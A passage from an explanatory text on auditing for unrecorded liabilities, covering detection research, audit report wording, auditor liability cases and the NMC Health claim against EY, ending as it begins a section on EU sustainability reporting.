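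These procedures might expose the €8 million loan from a director's relative. The relative's name might appear in the director's conflict-of-interest statement, and the auditor could then search for it in the company's contracts. But if the relative lent through a company registered in someone else's name, the auditor might never make the connection. A much larger case was alleged at NMC Health, a hospital company that collapsed in 2020. Its administrators sued its auditor, alleging a fraud that involved about $4 billion of hidden debt, according to Accountancy Today.

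### Events after the year end

Some obligations become visible only in the weeks before the auditor signs the report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2801*, auditors read the latest interim accounts and minutes, and ask managers about new guarantees or other possible losses, changes in long-term debt and dealings with related parties. They also question the company's lawyers. They do this at or near the date of the audit report to leave little time for something to happen unnoticed.

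A claim belongs to the year of the accident, so a later settlement can change that year's figures. Suppose a worker was injured in November and the company recorded €250,000 for the claim. If the company settles for €400,000 in February, before issuing its accounts, it must raise the December figure to €400,000.

Auditors have no duty to keep searching after the report date. FRC's *ISA (UK) 560 (Updated September 2025)* (2025) still requires them to act if they learn of something that might have changed their opinion. They must discuss it with management and, if management refuses to make a necessary correction, try to stop people from relying on the audit report. But a company that keeps a problem quiet until the report date has a good chance of avoiding the auditors' questions.

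### A guarantee of an affiliate's loan

Suppose the parent company of a hotel group owns 30% of an affiliated property developer. In June a bank lends the developer €30 million, and the parent's chief executive signs a guarantee that the parent will repay the loan if the developer cannot. The loan appears in the developer's accounts but not in the parent's. The parent receives no money and no invoice, but it should still report the guarantee, even if the developer will probably repay the loan.

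| Source | How the auditor might find the guarantee | What management would have to do to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | The directors approved it in June | Remove the page, or never ask the board |
| Bank confirmation | The lending bank lists it in a reply | Use a bank that the auditor does not know about, or forge the reply |
| Lawyer's letter | The law firm that drafted it comments on it | Leave it off the list |
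| Legal bills | An invoice describes the work | Hide the invoice, or have the developer pay it |
| The developer's accounts | A note names the parent as guarantor | Get the developer's managers to leave out the note |
| Events after the year end | The developer misses a payment and the bank contacts the parent | Keep the developer's payments going until the auditor signs, or hide the bank's letter |

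The lawyer's letter is the easiest check for management to get around. Under the ABA policy, the law firm discusses a contractual obligation only when management asks it to, so management can keep one out of the letter without anyone at the firm lying. Forging the bank's reply is much riskier because the auditor contacts the bank directly.

If the chief executive signed the guarantee alone, even an honest finance director could leave it off the list and sign the representation letter without knowing that either document was wrong.

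Using several sources helps less if one person can defeat them all. Suppose the minutes, the bank confirmation and the developer's accounts each have a 60% chance of revealing such a guarantee. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

**0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%**

Now suppose that in 30% of cases the chief executive bypasses the board, uses an unfamiliar bank and persuades the developer to leave out the note. All three sources then fail together. For each source still to succeed 60% of the time overall, it must succeed in six out of seven of the other cases. The chance that all three miss the guarantee becomes:

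**0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ = about 30%**

A fourth source that the chief executive controls would barely lower this figure. A public register might help more. In many countries lenders must register their claims over a company's property, so searching the register for the developer could give the auditor the bank's name. The auditor could then ask the parent for permission to write to the bank, and a refusal would be a warning sign.

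## How often auditors find omissions

The probabilities in the hotel group example are invented, because nobody knows how often auditors miss a guarantee. To calculate a detection rate, a researcher would need to know how many omissions auditors found and how many they missed:

**detection rate = omissions found ÷ (omissions found + omissions missed)**

Researchers can use audit files to count the omissions that auditors found, but omissions that nobody discovers do not appear in any file. Suppose the auditors of 1,000 companies find 60 material omissions. Their detection rate is 75% if they missed another 20 and 10% if they missed another 540, but their files would look the same in both cases.

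Some missed omissions come to light later, for example when a company goes bankrupt or corrects its old accounts. Including them makes the estimate of how often auditors find omissions more accurate, but it will still be too high if other omissions stay hidden.

Researchers do not fully agree on what a good audit is either. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) defines audit quality as how free audited accounts are of material misstatements. By that definition, an auditor whose clients all keep careful books can score well without finding anything.

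### Misstatements found in real audits

*Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003) draws on questionnaires that six Norwegian audit firms completed on 63 audits, nearly all of accounts for 1997. Five audits found no misstatements. The other 58 produced 717, of which the auditors discovered 537 and the clients themselves asked to correct 180. The researchers collected details of the five largest misstatements in each audit, 240 in all. They asked the firms to choose representative audits but could not check that they did.

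The study does not count omissions separately, though two of its categories come close. Auditors attributed 11.0% of the misstatements to cut-off or accrual errors. These could include timber that arrived in December but was recorded in January, or the reverse.

A narrower category covers documents that the company's information system failed to capture, such as the haulier's invoice. Auditors gave this as a cause of only 0.8% of the misstatements, or about two of the 240. In an earlier study with data from 1988, the figure was 6.5%. Companies with better software may have lost fewer documents, or auditors may have missed most of the lost ones. The data fit either explanation.

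*Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) reviewed earlier studies of this kind. Several found that errors in sales and receivables were mostly overstatements, while errors in payables were mostly understatements. In a study of Chinese companies in Hong Kong, however, payables tended to be overstated because the companies' controls did not allow for paying suppliers in advance.

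This pattern suggests that missing debts are a common problem in payables, but it does not show how common, because an understated debt may be in the ledger at too low an amount, like the steel supplier's bill with a missing zero. The pattern may also partly reflect what auditors look for. If they test sales mainly for overstatement and payables mainly for understatement, they will mostly find those errors.

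Caster and colleagues describe a similar problem with risk ratings. Several studies found fewer errors at companies that auditors had rated as low risk. The auditors may have been right about the risk, or they may have found fewer errors because they did less testing.

More recently, Maksymov, Peecher and colleagues surveyed 462 audit partners, the senior accountants who lead audits. According to their paper, *Audit Partners’ Role in Material Misstatement Resolution*, partners identify material misstatements in about 9% of audits of public companies and 15% of audits of private ones. These are shares of all audits, including those where the accounts were correct from the start, so they don't show what share of misstatements auditors catch. Auditors would be catching nine out of ten if 10% of public companies had a material misstatement before the audit, but only three out of ten if 30% did.

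### How auditors noticed the misstatements

Austen and colleagues also asked which procedure first revealed each of the largest misstatements, and compared the answers with those from a study of audits from 1984–85.

| What first revealed the misstatement | 1984–85 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client's staff | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| Comparing figures that should be related | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| Expectations based on earlier years | 21.5% | 6.9% |
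| Detailed tests of transactions and balances | 47.5% | 61.9% |
| Confirmation letters | Not reported | 5.0% |
| Observing the stock count | Not reported | 3.2% |
| Other procedures | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The first three methods can help with omissions because the auditor does not have to start from a ledger entry. An auditor who sees the furniture maker's payables fall sharply can ask why without knowing which invoices are missing. Auditors found about one in seven of the Norwegian misstatements by asking staff. Caster and colleagues describe a study of 28 insurance company audits in which auditors found more than 56% of 259 misstatements by asking staff or comparing figures.

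The table does not show how well each method works. Confirmation letters revealed 5.0% of the misstatements that auditors found in 1997, which could be because auditors sent few letters or because the letters often failed.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can get around not knowing the total number of errors by planting errors themselves. Caster and colleagues discuss five studies in which researchers altered customers' balances and sent confirmation letters to see whether the customers would notice. In Caster's 1990 study, customers detected and reported only 47% of the errors.

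In all five studies, the researchers planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements, and the letters revealed more of the overstatements. Customers have good reason to complain about a balance that is too high but may be happy to keep quiet about one that is too low.

The experiments tested only letters to customers. Suppliers have the opposite motive, so letters to them may reveal omissions better than these results suggest. The 47% also applies only to the letters, not to a whole audit, in which an auditor would normally use other tests as well.

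Other experiments gave auditors a case to study. In one, the case was a retailer whose accounts contained four material errors, and auditors who specialised in retail were better at identifying them. In another, specialists in banking and healthcare did poorly when the case came from outside their own industry. Industry knowledge probably matters even more for omissions, because the auditor has to know what should be in the accounts.

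People are often bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed whole branches, such as ignition faults, people, including experienced mechanics, greatly underestimated how many failures the diagram no longer covered.

The participants were not auditors, but auditors face a similar problem when management gives them a list of lawsuits or an explanation for an odd figure. Suppose the furniture maker's finance director says that payables fell because the company bought less timber. The auditor might confirm that timber purchases fell without asking whether the fall was large enough to explain the whole difference. A research review that Caster and colleagues cite found that auditors, especially inexperienced ones, struggled to think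 of and evaluate possible causes of unexpected figures. An auditor who has that difficulty would be tempted to accept a ready-made explanation from the client.

Auditors also tend to stick to familiar tests. *Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?* (Luo, 2011) describes an experiment in which auditors responded to a higher risk of fraud by putting more effort into the same procedures instead of choosing different ones. Luo then examined the records of 10 Chinese audit firms. When the risk was higher, the firms set lower thresholds for recording errors and requiring corrections, but they did not change their procedures or use more senior staff.

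More effort on the same test would not uncover the washing-machine company's hidden loan, because the loan does not appear in the records the auditor is checking.

### What inspectors find

Professional bodies and regulators review samples of completed audits. In December 2023 ACCA listed common failings that its reviewers had found in tests of completeness:

- Some auditors chose sales to test from ledger reports instead of from orders or till rolls.
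- Some checked only that sales invoices were numbered in sequence, "effectively confirming that the accounting system can count".
- Some compared recorded debts to suppliers with the invoices, and did not look for unrecorded ones.
- Some treated an account as low risk because its balance was small, without considering what might be missing from it.
- When a bank's letter was unavailable, some did nothing else to check whether the client had other accounts.

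For the last of these, ACCA suggests watching the client log in to online banking, which might reveal an account the auditor had not heard of.

These are basic errors, but ACCA does not say how many audits it reviewed or how many had each fault, so the list shows only that the faults recur.

The PCAOB and Britain's FRC also inspect audits. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for relying on lists and reports from the company without testing whether these were accurate and complete. The failure rate in such inspections is a poor measure of how often auditors miss omissions. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, and they usually fail an audit because the auditor gathered too little evidence, so the accounts may still be correct.

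### Who uncovers fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes a regular study of how fraud is discovered. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Investigators closed them between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm PBMares (2026). Tips brought 43% of the cases to light, according to *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026) from Brady Ware, another accounting firm.

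External auditors have found very few of the frauds in ACFE's data. In an older edition, they uncovered 3.0% of 1,438 cases, while 7.0% were discovered by accident, according to the news site The American Genius.

The 3% figure comes from ACFE's studies of fraud that people commit against their own employers, including theft and bribery as well as false accounts, so it doesn't measure how often auditors catch material omissions. The median loss in the 2026 edition was $104,000, which is too small to be material at many large companies. The washing-machine company's auditor, who set materiality at €1 million, would not plan tests to catch a theft of that size. ACFE's cases also exclude frauds that nobody discovered.

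Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, cases that matter more to auditors. They concluded that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on auditors, investors or the SEC. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

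This is stronger evidence against auditors, because frauds at large companies are more often material. But the study covers only frauds that became public, so auditors' failures are more likely to appear in the data than their successes. If an auditor finds a hidden €8 million loan and the company records it before publishing its accounts, there may be no public case to count.

Data on fraudsters' methods have a different bias. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Hermanson, 2000) drew on American fraud cases from 1987 to 1997 compiled for COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations. If hidden debts are harder to discover than invented sales, any collection of known cases will underrepresent frauds that understate liabilities.

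### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

Economists have used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, investors and journalists became suspicious of Andersen's other clients, and those clients had to hire new auditors. If those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud discovered at them suggests how much went undetected elsewhere.

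Suppose investigators expose fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and at 1% of other companies. If the true rate is the same in both groups, at least 3% of the other companies must also have committed fraud. At most a third of their frauds came to light:

**1% ÷ 3% = 33%**

The economists' best estimate was about 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. When they counted only frauds that auditors had helped to expose, they got 29%. These are upper limits, because even the closer scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed some frauds.

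The result holds only if Andersen's clients were similar to other companies before the scandal. The economists compared the two groups on several measures of misreporting from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. But most of the fraud cases were allegations that companies settled out of court. The cases also covered many kinds of misreporting, so the detection rate for hidden debts alone could be quite different.

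### Corrections before publication

Much of an auditor's effect on the accounts happens before outsiders see them. Caster and colleagues cite an analysis that combined nine studies of more than 1,500 audits. On average, audit corrections reduced profits and assets by two to eight times the smallest amount that would count as material, which the analysis set at 5% of net income or 0.5% of total revenue or assets. For a company with a profit of €4 million, 5% is €200,000, so a typical correction would reduce profit by €400,000 to €1.6 million.

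This is good evidence that audits make published accounts more accurate, but weaker evidence about omissions. Recording a missing bill usually lowers profit, but so does removing an invented sale, and the averages combine the two.

Companies also leave some misstatements uncorrected after the auditor has found them. In the Norwegian study, auditors waived about 35% of the largest misstatements, meaning they accepted the accounts without the correction. The average waived amount was $136,900, well below the average materiality of $373,000, but three waived omissions of that size would total $410,700. The partners surveyed by Maksymov and colleagues said they waived even some material misstatements after considering qualitative factors.

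In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper studied a large sample of PCAOB-inspected audits and linked waived corrections to material misstatements and to companies' incentives to meet earnings targets. Waiving a correction may not cause the later misstatement, since managers under pressure to meet a target may both resist corrections and keep worse accounts. But a debt that an auditor has found can be missing from the published accounts if the auditor waives the correction.

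In *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang compared Chinese companies' profits before and after the audit. They found that auditors' corrections made profits smoother and more persistent from year to year, and improved the quality of accruals, such as entries for costs not yet paid. But the corrections did not reduce an unusual jump in the number of companies just above zero profit. Such a jump is a common sign that managers have turned small losses into small profits, perhaps by leaving out a bill.

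Another Chinese study, *Earnings management, audit adjustments, and the financing of corporate acquisitions* (2018), concluded that auditors were justified in reducing the profits of companies that were about to buy other businesses with their own shares. Warnings in the audit reports suggested that the reductions had not corrected every irregularity.

Stricter rules may lead to fewer corrections. China began requiring auditors to report publicly on weaknesses in some companies' internal controls. Lennox and Wu (2022), in *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality*, argue that this increased conflict between auditors and clients and made auditors less likely to detect and correct misstatements. Both sides had more to lose when an auditor found an error, because it could also expose a weak control.

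Audits may also deter omissions. A finance director who expects the auditor to write to the bank may record a loan instead of hiding it, and the audit file will show only a correctly recorded loan. Knowing that an audit was coming may have led staff to make some of the 180 corrections that Norwegian clients requested, but staff might have found the same errors in ordinary year-end work.

To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare audited companies with similar unaudited ones. This is difficult because large companies generally must have an audit, and small companies that choose one may differ from those that don't. An owner who pays for a voluntary audit may also hire a better bookkeeper, so researchers who simply compared the two groups could credit the auditor with the bookkeeper's work.

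## What the audit report promises and who is liable for omissions

At the end of an audit, the auditor writes a report that the company publishes with its accounts. Outsiders don't see the audit file, so this short report is usually their only evidence of what the auditor looked for. If a large debt later turns out to be missing from the accounts, lawyers argue about what the report promised and whether the auditor did enough work to justify signing it.

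### The standard wording

The PCAOB's *AS 3101* sets the wording for a clean report on an American listed company. The auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board, gives the opinion first, and then explains its basis.

| What the report states | What this means for a missing debt |
|---|---|
| The financial statements are management's responsibility | Management should have recorded the debt |
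| The auditor's responsibility is to express an opinion on them | The auditor answers for the search and the opinion, not for the bookkeeping |
| The auditor sought reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, "whether due to error or fraud" | The search should cover lost invoices and hidden loans alike, if they are material |
| The auditor examined evidence "on a test basis" | Nobody read every contract or checked every payment |
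| The accounts are fair, in all material respects, under a named reporting framework | The opinion does not cover a debt that the framework lets the company leave out |

The audit report does not use the word "completeness." To see that the report covers omissions, readers have to know that accountants count an omission as a misstatement.

The American wording also contains no warning that a well-hidden fraud may escape a proper audit. The international report, governed by ISA 700, includes a warning that reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, and that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error because fraud may involve collusion, forgery or intentional omissions. The warning is accurate, but it appears in the reports of both honest and dishonest companies, so it does not help a shareholder tell them apart.

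Critical audit matters are material matters that required especially difficult judgements and that the auditor discussed, or should have discussed, with the audit committee. The building firm's dispute with the bakery might be one. The PCAOB forbids auditors to use this part of the audit report to play down their responsibility. Auditors cannot include a loan they never heard of, however large it is.

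### When the auditor cannot test completeness

Suppose a charity reports income of €2 million, including €200,000 that volunteers collected in tins on the street. Each volunteer opens the tin at home, counts the money and brings it to the office. The auditor can match every recorded sum to a bank deposit, but nobody recorded what was in the tins before the volunteers opened them.

With materiality set at €40,000, the missing cash would be material if volunteers had kept one sixth of an original €240,000. The auditor has no reason to think they did, but cannot rule it out. *ISA 705 (Revised)*, the international standard on reports that are not clean, covers cases like this, in which direct tests cannot provide enough evidence and the company's controls do not work. The auditor may still give a clean opinion if another procedure provides the missing evidence. For example, if the charity had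 sent volunteers out in pairs for half the year, the auditor could have compared the average amount per tin in each half. Without such a procedure, the opinion depends on how much of the accounts the problem could affect.

| | Material, but limited to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor knows the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion (the accounts are not fair) |
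| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it affects many parts of the accounts or could represent a large proportion of them. Street collections make up a tenth of this charity's income, so the auditor would probably qualify the opinion. If they made up €1.8 million of its €2 million income, the auditor would probably disclaim an opinion.

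In a qualified opinion, the auditor would describe the accounts as fair "except for" the possible effects of any unrecorded donations, since "subject to" is too weak a phrase. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the exception must concern those possible effects and not merely the gap in the auditor's work. Donors learn where money could be missing, but not whether any is. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives all the main reasons for not expressing an opinion but leaves out the procedures it performed, because a long list of completed work might make the disclaimer look less serious.

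Small companies run by their owners present a similar difficulty, because one person may take the orders, bank the money and keep the books. In the 1980s the British audit profession had a model report for these companies that let auditors state that they had accepted the directors' assurances that the records were complete. The profession later dropped it. The wording was candid, but it left readers to guess whether the auditor had enough evidence for an opinion.

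Sometimes managers cause the gap themselves. Suppose the hotel group's chief executive refuses to let the auditor write to the bank that lent €30 million to the group's affiliated property developer. Under ISA 705, the auditor must ask management to lift the restriction, go to the board if management refuses, and look for another way to get the evidence. If these steps fail and the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive, the auditor must resign if the law allows, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. The PCAOB usually expects a disclaimer when a client significantly restricts the audit.

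If the auditor has already found the group's guarantee of that loan and management refuses to disclose it, the auditor has enough evidence to know that the accounts are wrong, so it must give a qualified or adverse opinion. Both sets of standards also require the auditor to include the missing information in its own report where practicable, so shareholders may still learn about the guarantee.

Uncertainty about the future is not a scope limitation either. Nobody can know at year end whether the building firm will lose its case, but an auditor can still give a clean opinion if the available evidence supports management's estimate. If the firm withholds a written assessment of the case, however, the PCAOB treats the missing evidence as a scope limitation.

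### Why listed companies cannot publish a scope-limited report

A charity can publish a qualified report and carry on, but a company listed in the United States generally cannot. In the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*, the staff refuse accounts if the auditor qualified the opinion because the audit's scope was limited. Their reason is that the auditor could not perform all the procedures that professional standards require. They also refuse opinions qualified because the disclosures are incomplete.

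The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a guide by the same staff, treats a scope qualification or a disclaimer as meaning that the required audit has not taken place. The company's annual report then counts as late, which can stop it from using simplified procedures to sell new shares. The staff rarely grant waivers, and the company must obtain one before it files.

This gives the auditor a powerful threat, because a finance director who withholds a listed company's bank statements risks leaving it without valid accounts. It also discourages the auditor from admitting that it could not check something, because reporting even a modest gap in the evidence causes a crisis for a listed client. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to persuade itself that weak evidence is enough.

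### Liability for lack of care

English judges set out the auditor's legal duty in the 1890s, and *Accountants’ Legal Responsibility* (Levy, 1954) reprints the main judgments. In *Re Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896), a mill manager had exaggerated the company's stock of cotton and yarn for four years to make a failing business look healthy. The auditors copied his figures into the balance sheet and labelled them "as per manager's certificate". They could have exposed him by taking the opening stock, adding the year's purchases and subtracting the sales. The trial judge thought they should have done so and ordered them to repay dividends that the company had paid out of profits it never made.

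The Court of Appeal reversed the order. Lord Justice Lindley held that an auditor "is not an insurer" and owes only reasonable care and skill, and that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The manager had a high reputation and nobody suspected him. Lord Justice Lopes added that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", although an auditor who finds something suspicious must "probe it to the bottom". *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor* (Chandler, 1998) reports that the comparison was already in common use when Lopes made it.

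Four years after Kingston, which concerned an inflated asset, Ireland's Court of Appeal decided *Irish Woollen Co v Tyson*, a case about debts missing from the accounts. Staff at a cloth company had hidden suppliers' invoices or held them back until the next accounting period, and by the end of 1894 the missing invoices came to £4,095. The purpose was to make the company look prosperous, and nobody seems to have pocketed any money.

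The auditor, Kevans, could have caught the omissions by comparing suppliers' statements with the ledger. All but one of the accountants who testified said that auditors did this only when they were suspicious, and Lord Justice Holmes would not have called it negligent to skip the step in an ordinary audit. But Kevans had agreed to check the books every month for a higher fee, and the ledger contained warning signs. In one supplier's account for 1893, someone had added about £699 of backdated invoices after the auditor had worked out the year-end position. Lord Justice FitzGibbon, comparing the auditor to a watchdog, asked whether he was not "bound to bark". The judges held Kevans liable for the damage that the understated debts had caused since January 1892.

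The two decisions are consistent because both courts asked what a careful auditor would have noticed, and only the Irish auditor had overlooked warnings in the books he was checking. The Supreme Court of Canada later applied the Kingston test in a case where a cashier had stolen for nearly six years. It held that auditors who had no reason to suspect him did not have to compare his bank deposit slips with the cash book in detail.

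The test still applies, but careful auditors now do much more. In 1896 Lindley said that taking stock was no part of an auditor's duty. Under ISA 705, a client's refusal to let the auditor watch the stock count is now a scope limitation. Auditors now routinely check suppliers' statements, which Kevans's colleagues rarely opened, for unrecorded liabilities. A modern court would probably not excuse an auditor who relied on a manager's certificate for a large figure that was easy to check.

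### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim today, a claimant generally has to show that the auditor owed it a duty of care, that the work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent auditor, and that this caused a loss. In the case of the washing-machine company's unrecorded €900,000 repair bill, the auditor is not liable if it tested payments, read the file of disputed bills and asked the right people, but the bill was in a manager's car. If the bill was in the file and the auditor never opened the file, the auditor was probably careless. But the company always owed the roofing firm that money, so the auditor's failure to mention the bill did not in itself cause a loss. The company would have to show some further harm, such as a dividend that it would not otherwise have paid.

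Courts can limit damages even when auditors were negligent. In *Craig v Anyon*, a New York case from the 1920s that Levy also reprints, an employee had defrauded a firm of brokers for almost five years while its auditors reported nothing wrong. The jury found the auditors negligent and put the loss at $1,177,805. The trial court awarded only the $2,000 the brokers had paid for the audits, because it thought only this sum resulted directly from the negligence. New York's highest court let the result stand.

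Many people who rely on accounts cannot sue the auditor for negligence. Caparo bought shares in a business and then took it over, relying, it said, on accounts that overstated the profits. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that the auditor owed no duty of care to Caparo as an investor. In English law, a public company's auditor normally owes its duty to the company and to the shareholders as a body, so a claim over a hidden debt often comes from the administrators or liquidators of the company that hid it.

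Regulators can penalise auditors without proving that anyone lost money or that the accounts were wrong. In July 2026 the FRC fined EY, one of the four largest audit firms, £1,197,000 over its audit of the furniture retailer Made.com, and fined the partner in charge £49,000. According to the FRC's *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Ms Julie Carlyle* (2026), the auditors had failed to test management's forecasts properly. The FRC did not question whether the accounts were true and fair.

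### NMC Health's claim against EY

NMC Health, a hospital company based in Abu Dhabi, was in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market. Its market value peaked at £8.6 billion in August 2018. In December 2019 Muddy Waters, an American firm that bets on falling share prices, alleged that NMC had inflated its earnings and concealed debts and related party transactions. By April 2020 NMC was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. In 2023 Britain's financial regulator found that NMC had kept two sets of accounting records and understated its debt by $4 billion, according to City AM's *EY coughs up over £100m to settle NMC Health court conflict*.

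EY gave clean opinions on NMC's accounts from 2012 to 2018. NMC's administrators, from Alvarez & Marsal, sued EY in 2022. They sought £1.94 billion plus interest, mostly over undisclosed guarantees, The National (2026) reports. These guarantees, like the hotel group's, would not normally have produced an invoice.

At the trial, which began in London in May 2025, the administrators argued that EY had missed one warning after another:

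- EY had failed to scrutinise NMC's general ledger, according to Accountancy Age's *EY faces £2bn lawsuit over “extremely serious” audit failings at NMC Health* (2025).
- A creditor's statement should have "prompted major investigation", according to Scottish Financial News' *Regulator found ‘extremely serious’ failings in EY’s NMC audit*.
- An EY partner had given in to NMC's threats to end the engagement and had stopped being objective.

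The administrators' lawyers also quoted a provisional FRC report on the 2018 audit. According to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Slammed EY’s NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say* (2025), they said the regulator had found "a complete lack of professional skepticism". The FRC had not published the report, and EY said it had challenged the findings comprehensively.

EY denied the whole claim. Its defence was that a sophisticated fraud had duped its auditors, according to Insurance Journal's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026). The strength of this defence depends on the check. A careful auditor may well accept a skilfully forged reply from a bank, but skilful forgeries elsewhere do not excuse an auditor who never examines the ledger. Examining the ledger may reveal even unrecorded debts, because a company with two sets of books has to make its published accounts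 differ from its real records somewhere, and an auditor who compares them may find the difference.

The court never decided between these arguments, because NMC discontinued the claim on 29 January 2026, after the hearings had ended in October 2025. Each side paid its own costs, according to ION Analytics' *NMC drops GBP 2.4bn English negligence claim against EY*. The settlement was confidential and EY admitted no liability, but NMC had received £105.5 million, according to the administrators' next progress report. That was about 5% of the sum it had sought before interest.

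*NMC Health v EY* (Bubb Humfryes, 2026), a commentary from the law firm DAC Beachcroft that is sympathetic to auditors, calls the settlement a solid result for EY. It reports that the administrators repaid about £48 million to the investors who had funded the lawsuit, plus a return of about £22 million, which leaves roughly £35 million before other costs. The low figure suggests that the administrators doubted they would recover anything close to the full claim, but it does not show which of their allegations were weak. They may have had good evidence of carelessness and still feared that the judge would reduce the damages because NMC's own managers were dishonest.

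Bubb Humfryes lists several legal questions that the settlement left open: how sophisticated a fraud must be to excuse an auditor, how far EY in London could rely on the EY firms abroad that did much of the work, and what losses NMC would have avoided if EY had raised the alarm. The people who received the warning might have ignored it if they were part of the fraud.

In a separate case in November 2026, a court in Abu Dhabi found that NMC's founder, BR Shetty, had knowingly taken part in an eight-year fraud (Paul, 2026, *Abu Dhabi court finds NMC Health founder Dr BR Shetty liable*). It also held the former chief executive, Prasanth Manghat, liable for fraudulent trading (Thyagarajan, *NMC founder BR Shetty held liable for $5.4 billion healthcare fraud*). The ruling supports EY's statement that managers committed a fraud, but it does not settle whether a careful auditor would have uncovered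 it.

### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit covers and what it does cover. Chandler (1996), in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*, notes that the first edition of Lawrence Dicksee's textbook *Auditing* (1892) described disagreement within the profession itself about its responsibilities, partly because courts had decided so few cases.

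In 1993 Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher in New Zealand, divided the gap according to its cause. Her categories fit omissions well:

- **Unreasonable expectations.** A shareholder may blame the auditor for not warning of the floor sealant claims, although nobody knew that the sealant was harmful.
- **Deficient standards.** A shareholder may reasonably expect the auditor to learn of the furniture maker's faulty bolts from its lawyers, but American standards accept a lawyer's letter that does not mention them.
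- **Deficient performance.** An auditor may look for missing debts only among the recorded ones, although the standards already forbid relying on this.

The profession has mostly answered by explaining the limits of an audit more clearly, which is why the international report now describes everyone's duties at length. The profession also argues that wider duties cost money. In 2023 the PCAOB proposed that auditors do more to detect clients' breaches of the law. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, supported stronger duties in principle (CAQ, 2023). But it shared a PCAOB board member's concern that successive new rules would make audits much more expensive and "fundamentally alter the role of auditors" before anyone had weighed the overall costs and benefits. Lopes made a similar point in 1896, when he called auditors' work laborious and their pay moderate.

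Bubb Humfryes also raises fairness, since much of any award against EY would have gone to the banks that lent to NMC, and he suggests that they were better placed than EY to investigate the company before lending. This argument is persuasive for a bank's own loan but weaker for debts to other lenders, because a bank cannot easily see what a borrower owes elsewhere or has guaranteed, and it reads audited accounts partly to find out.

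Critics reply that better explanations can correct only unreasonable expectations. A shareholder who expects the auditor to follow up a suspicious statement from a creditor has not misunderstood what an audit is. McGarr Solicitors, an Irish law firm, calls the watchdog standard a very limited view of what people could expect of auditors even in 1896, but agrees that auditors should not have to insure against every error.

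Some accountants have welcomed liability. Levy quotes a 1908 speech in which J. E. Sterrett, a leading American accountant, predicted that legal liability would increase public confidence in auditors' work and deter "the careless or the indifferent". A settlement like EY's may still deter carelessness, but without a judgment, other auditors cannot learn which checks the court would have expected. Readers of audit reports know even less, because the standard wording does not identify the banks the auditor wrote to or the records it searched for missing debts. A clean opinion after a thorough search therefore looks much the same to them as one after a poor search.

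## Assurance when no accounting rule fixes what must be reported

An auditor who finds the haulier's lost invoice can point to an accounting rule that required the company to record the debt. Companies also report on matters such as pollution and working conditions. The rules for these reports specify how to report on a topic, but the company decides which topics are important enough to include. Anyone who checks such a report has to judge that choice as well as the facts and figures.

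The European Union has the most developed system of this kind. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires large companies to prepare a sustainability statement under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), publish it, and have an outside party check it.

### How a company chooses its topics

The ESRS cover ten broad topics, including climate change, pollution and workers in the supply chain. A company decides which of them to report on through a double materiality assessment. A topic is material if it passes either of two tests:

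- **Impact materiality:** the company, or a business it buys from or sells to, has a significant actual or potential effect on people or the environment.
- **Financial materiality:** the topic could significantly affect the company's own finances.

Suppose a chocolate maker has 3,000 employees and annual turnover of €900 million. If children harvest cocoa on its suppliers' farms, its sustainability statement should report this as a material impact, even if it never costs the company anything. If a drought could double the price of cocoa, the statement should also report that as a material financial risk, although the company did nothing to cause it.

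To find such issues, the company lists its possible impacts and risks, rates them, and drops those below a threshold. It rates an impact's severity by how grave, how widespread and how hard to undo it is. If the impact has not happened yet, the company also considers how likely it is. The ESRS set no numerical threshold, so suppose the chocolate maker scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and reports anything that scores 12 or more.

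| Possible impact | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers clear forest to plant cocoa | 4 | 5 | 20 | Report |
| Children work on farms that the company has just started buying from | 5 | 2 | 10 | Leave out |
| A factory spills chemicals into a river | 4 | 2 | 8 | Leave out |

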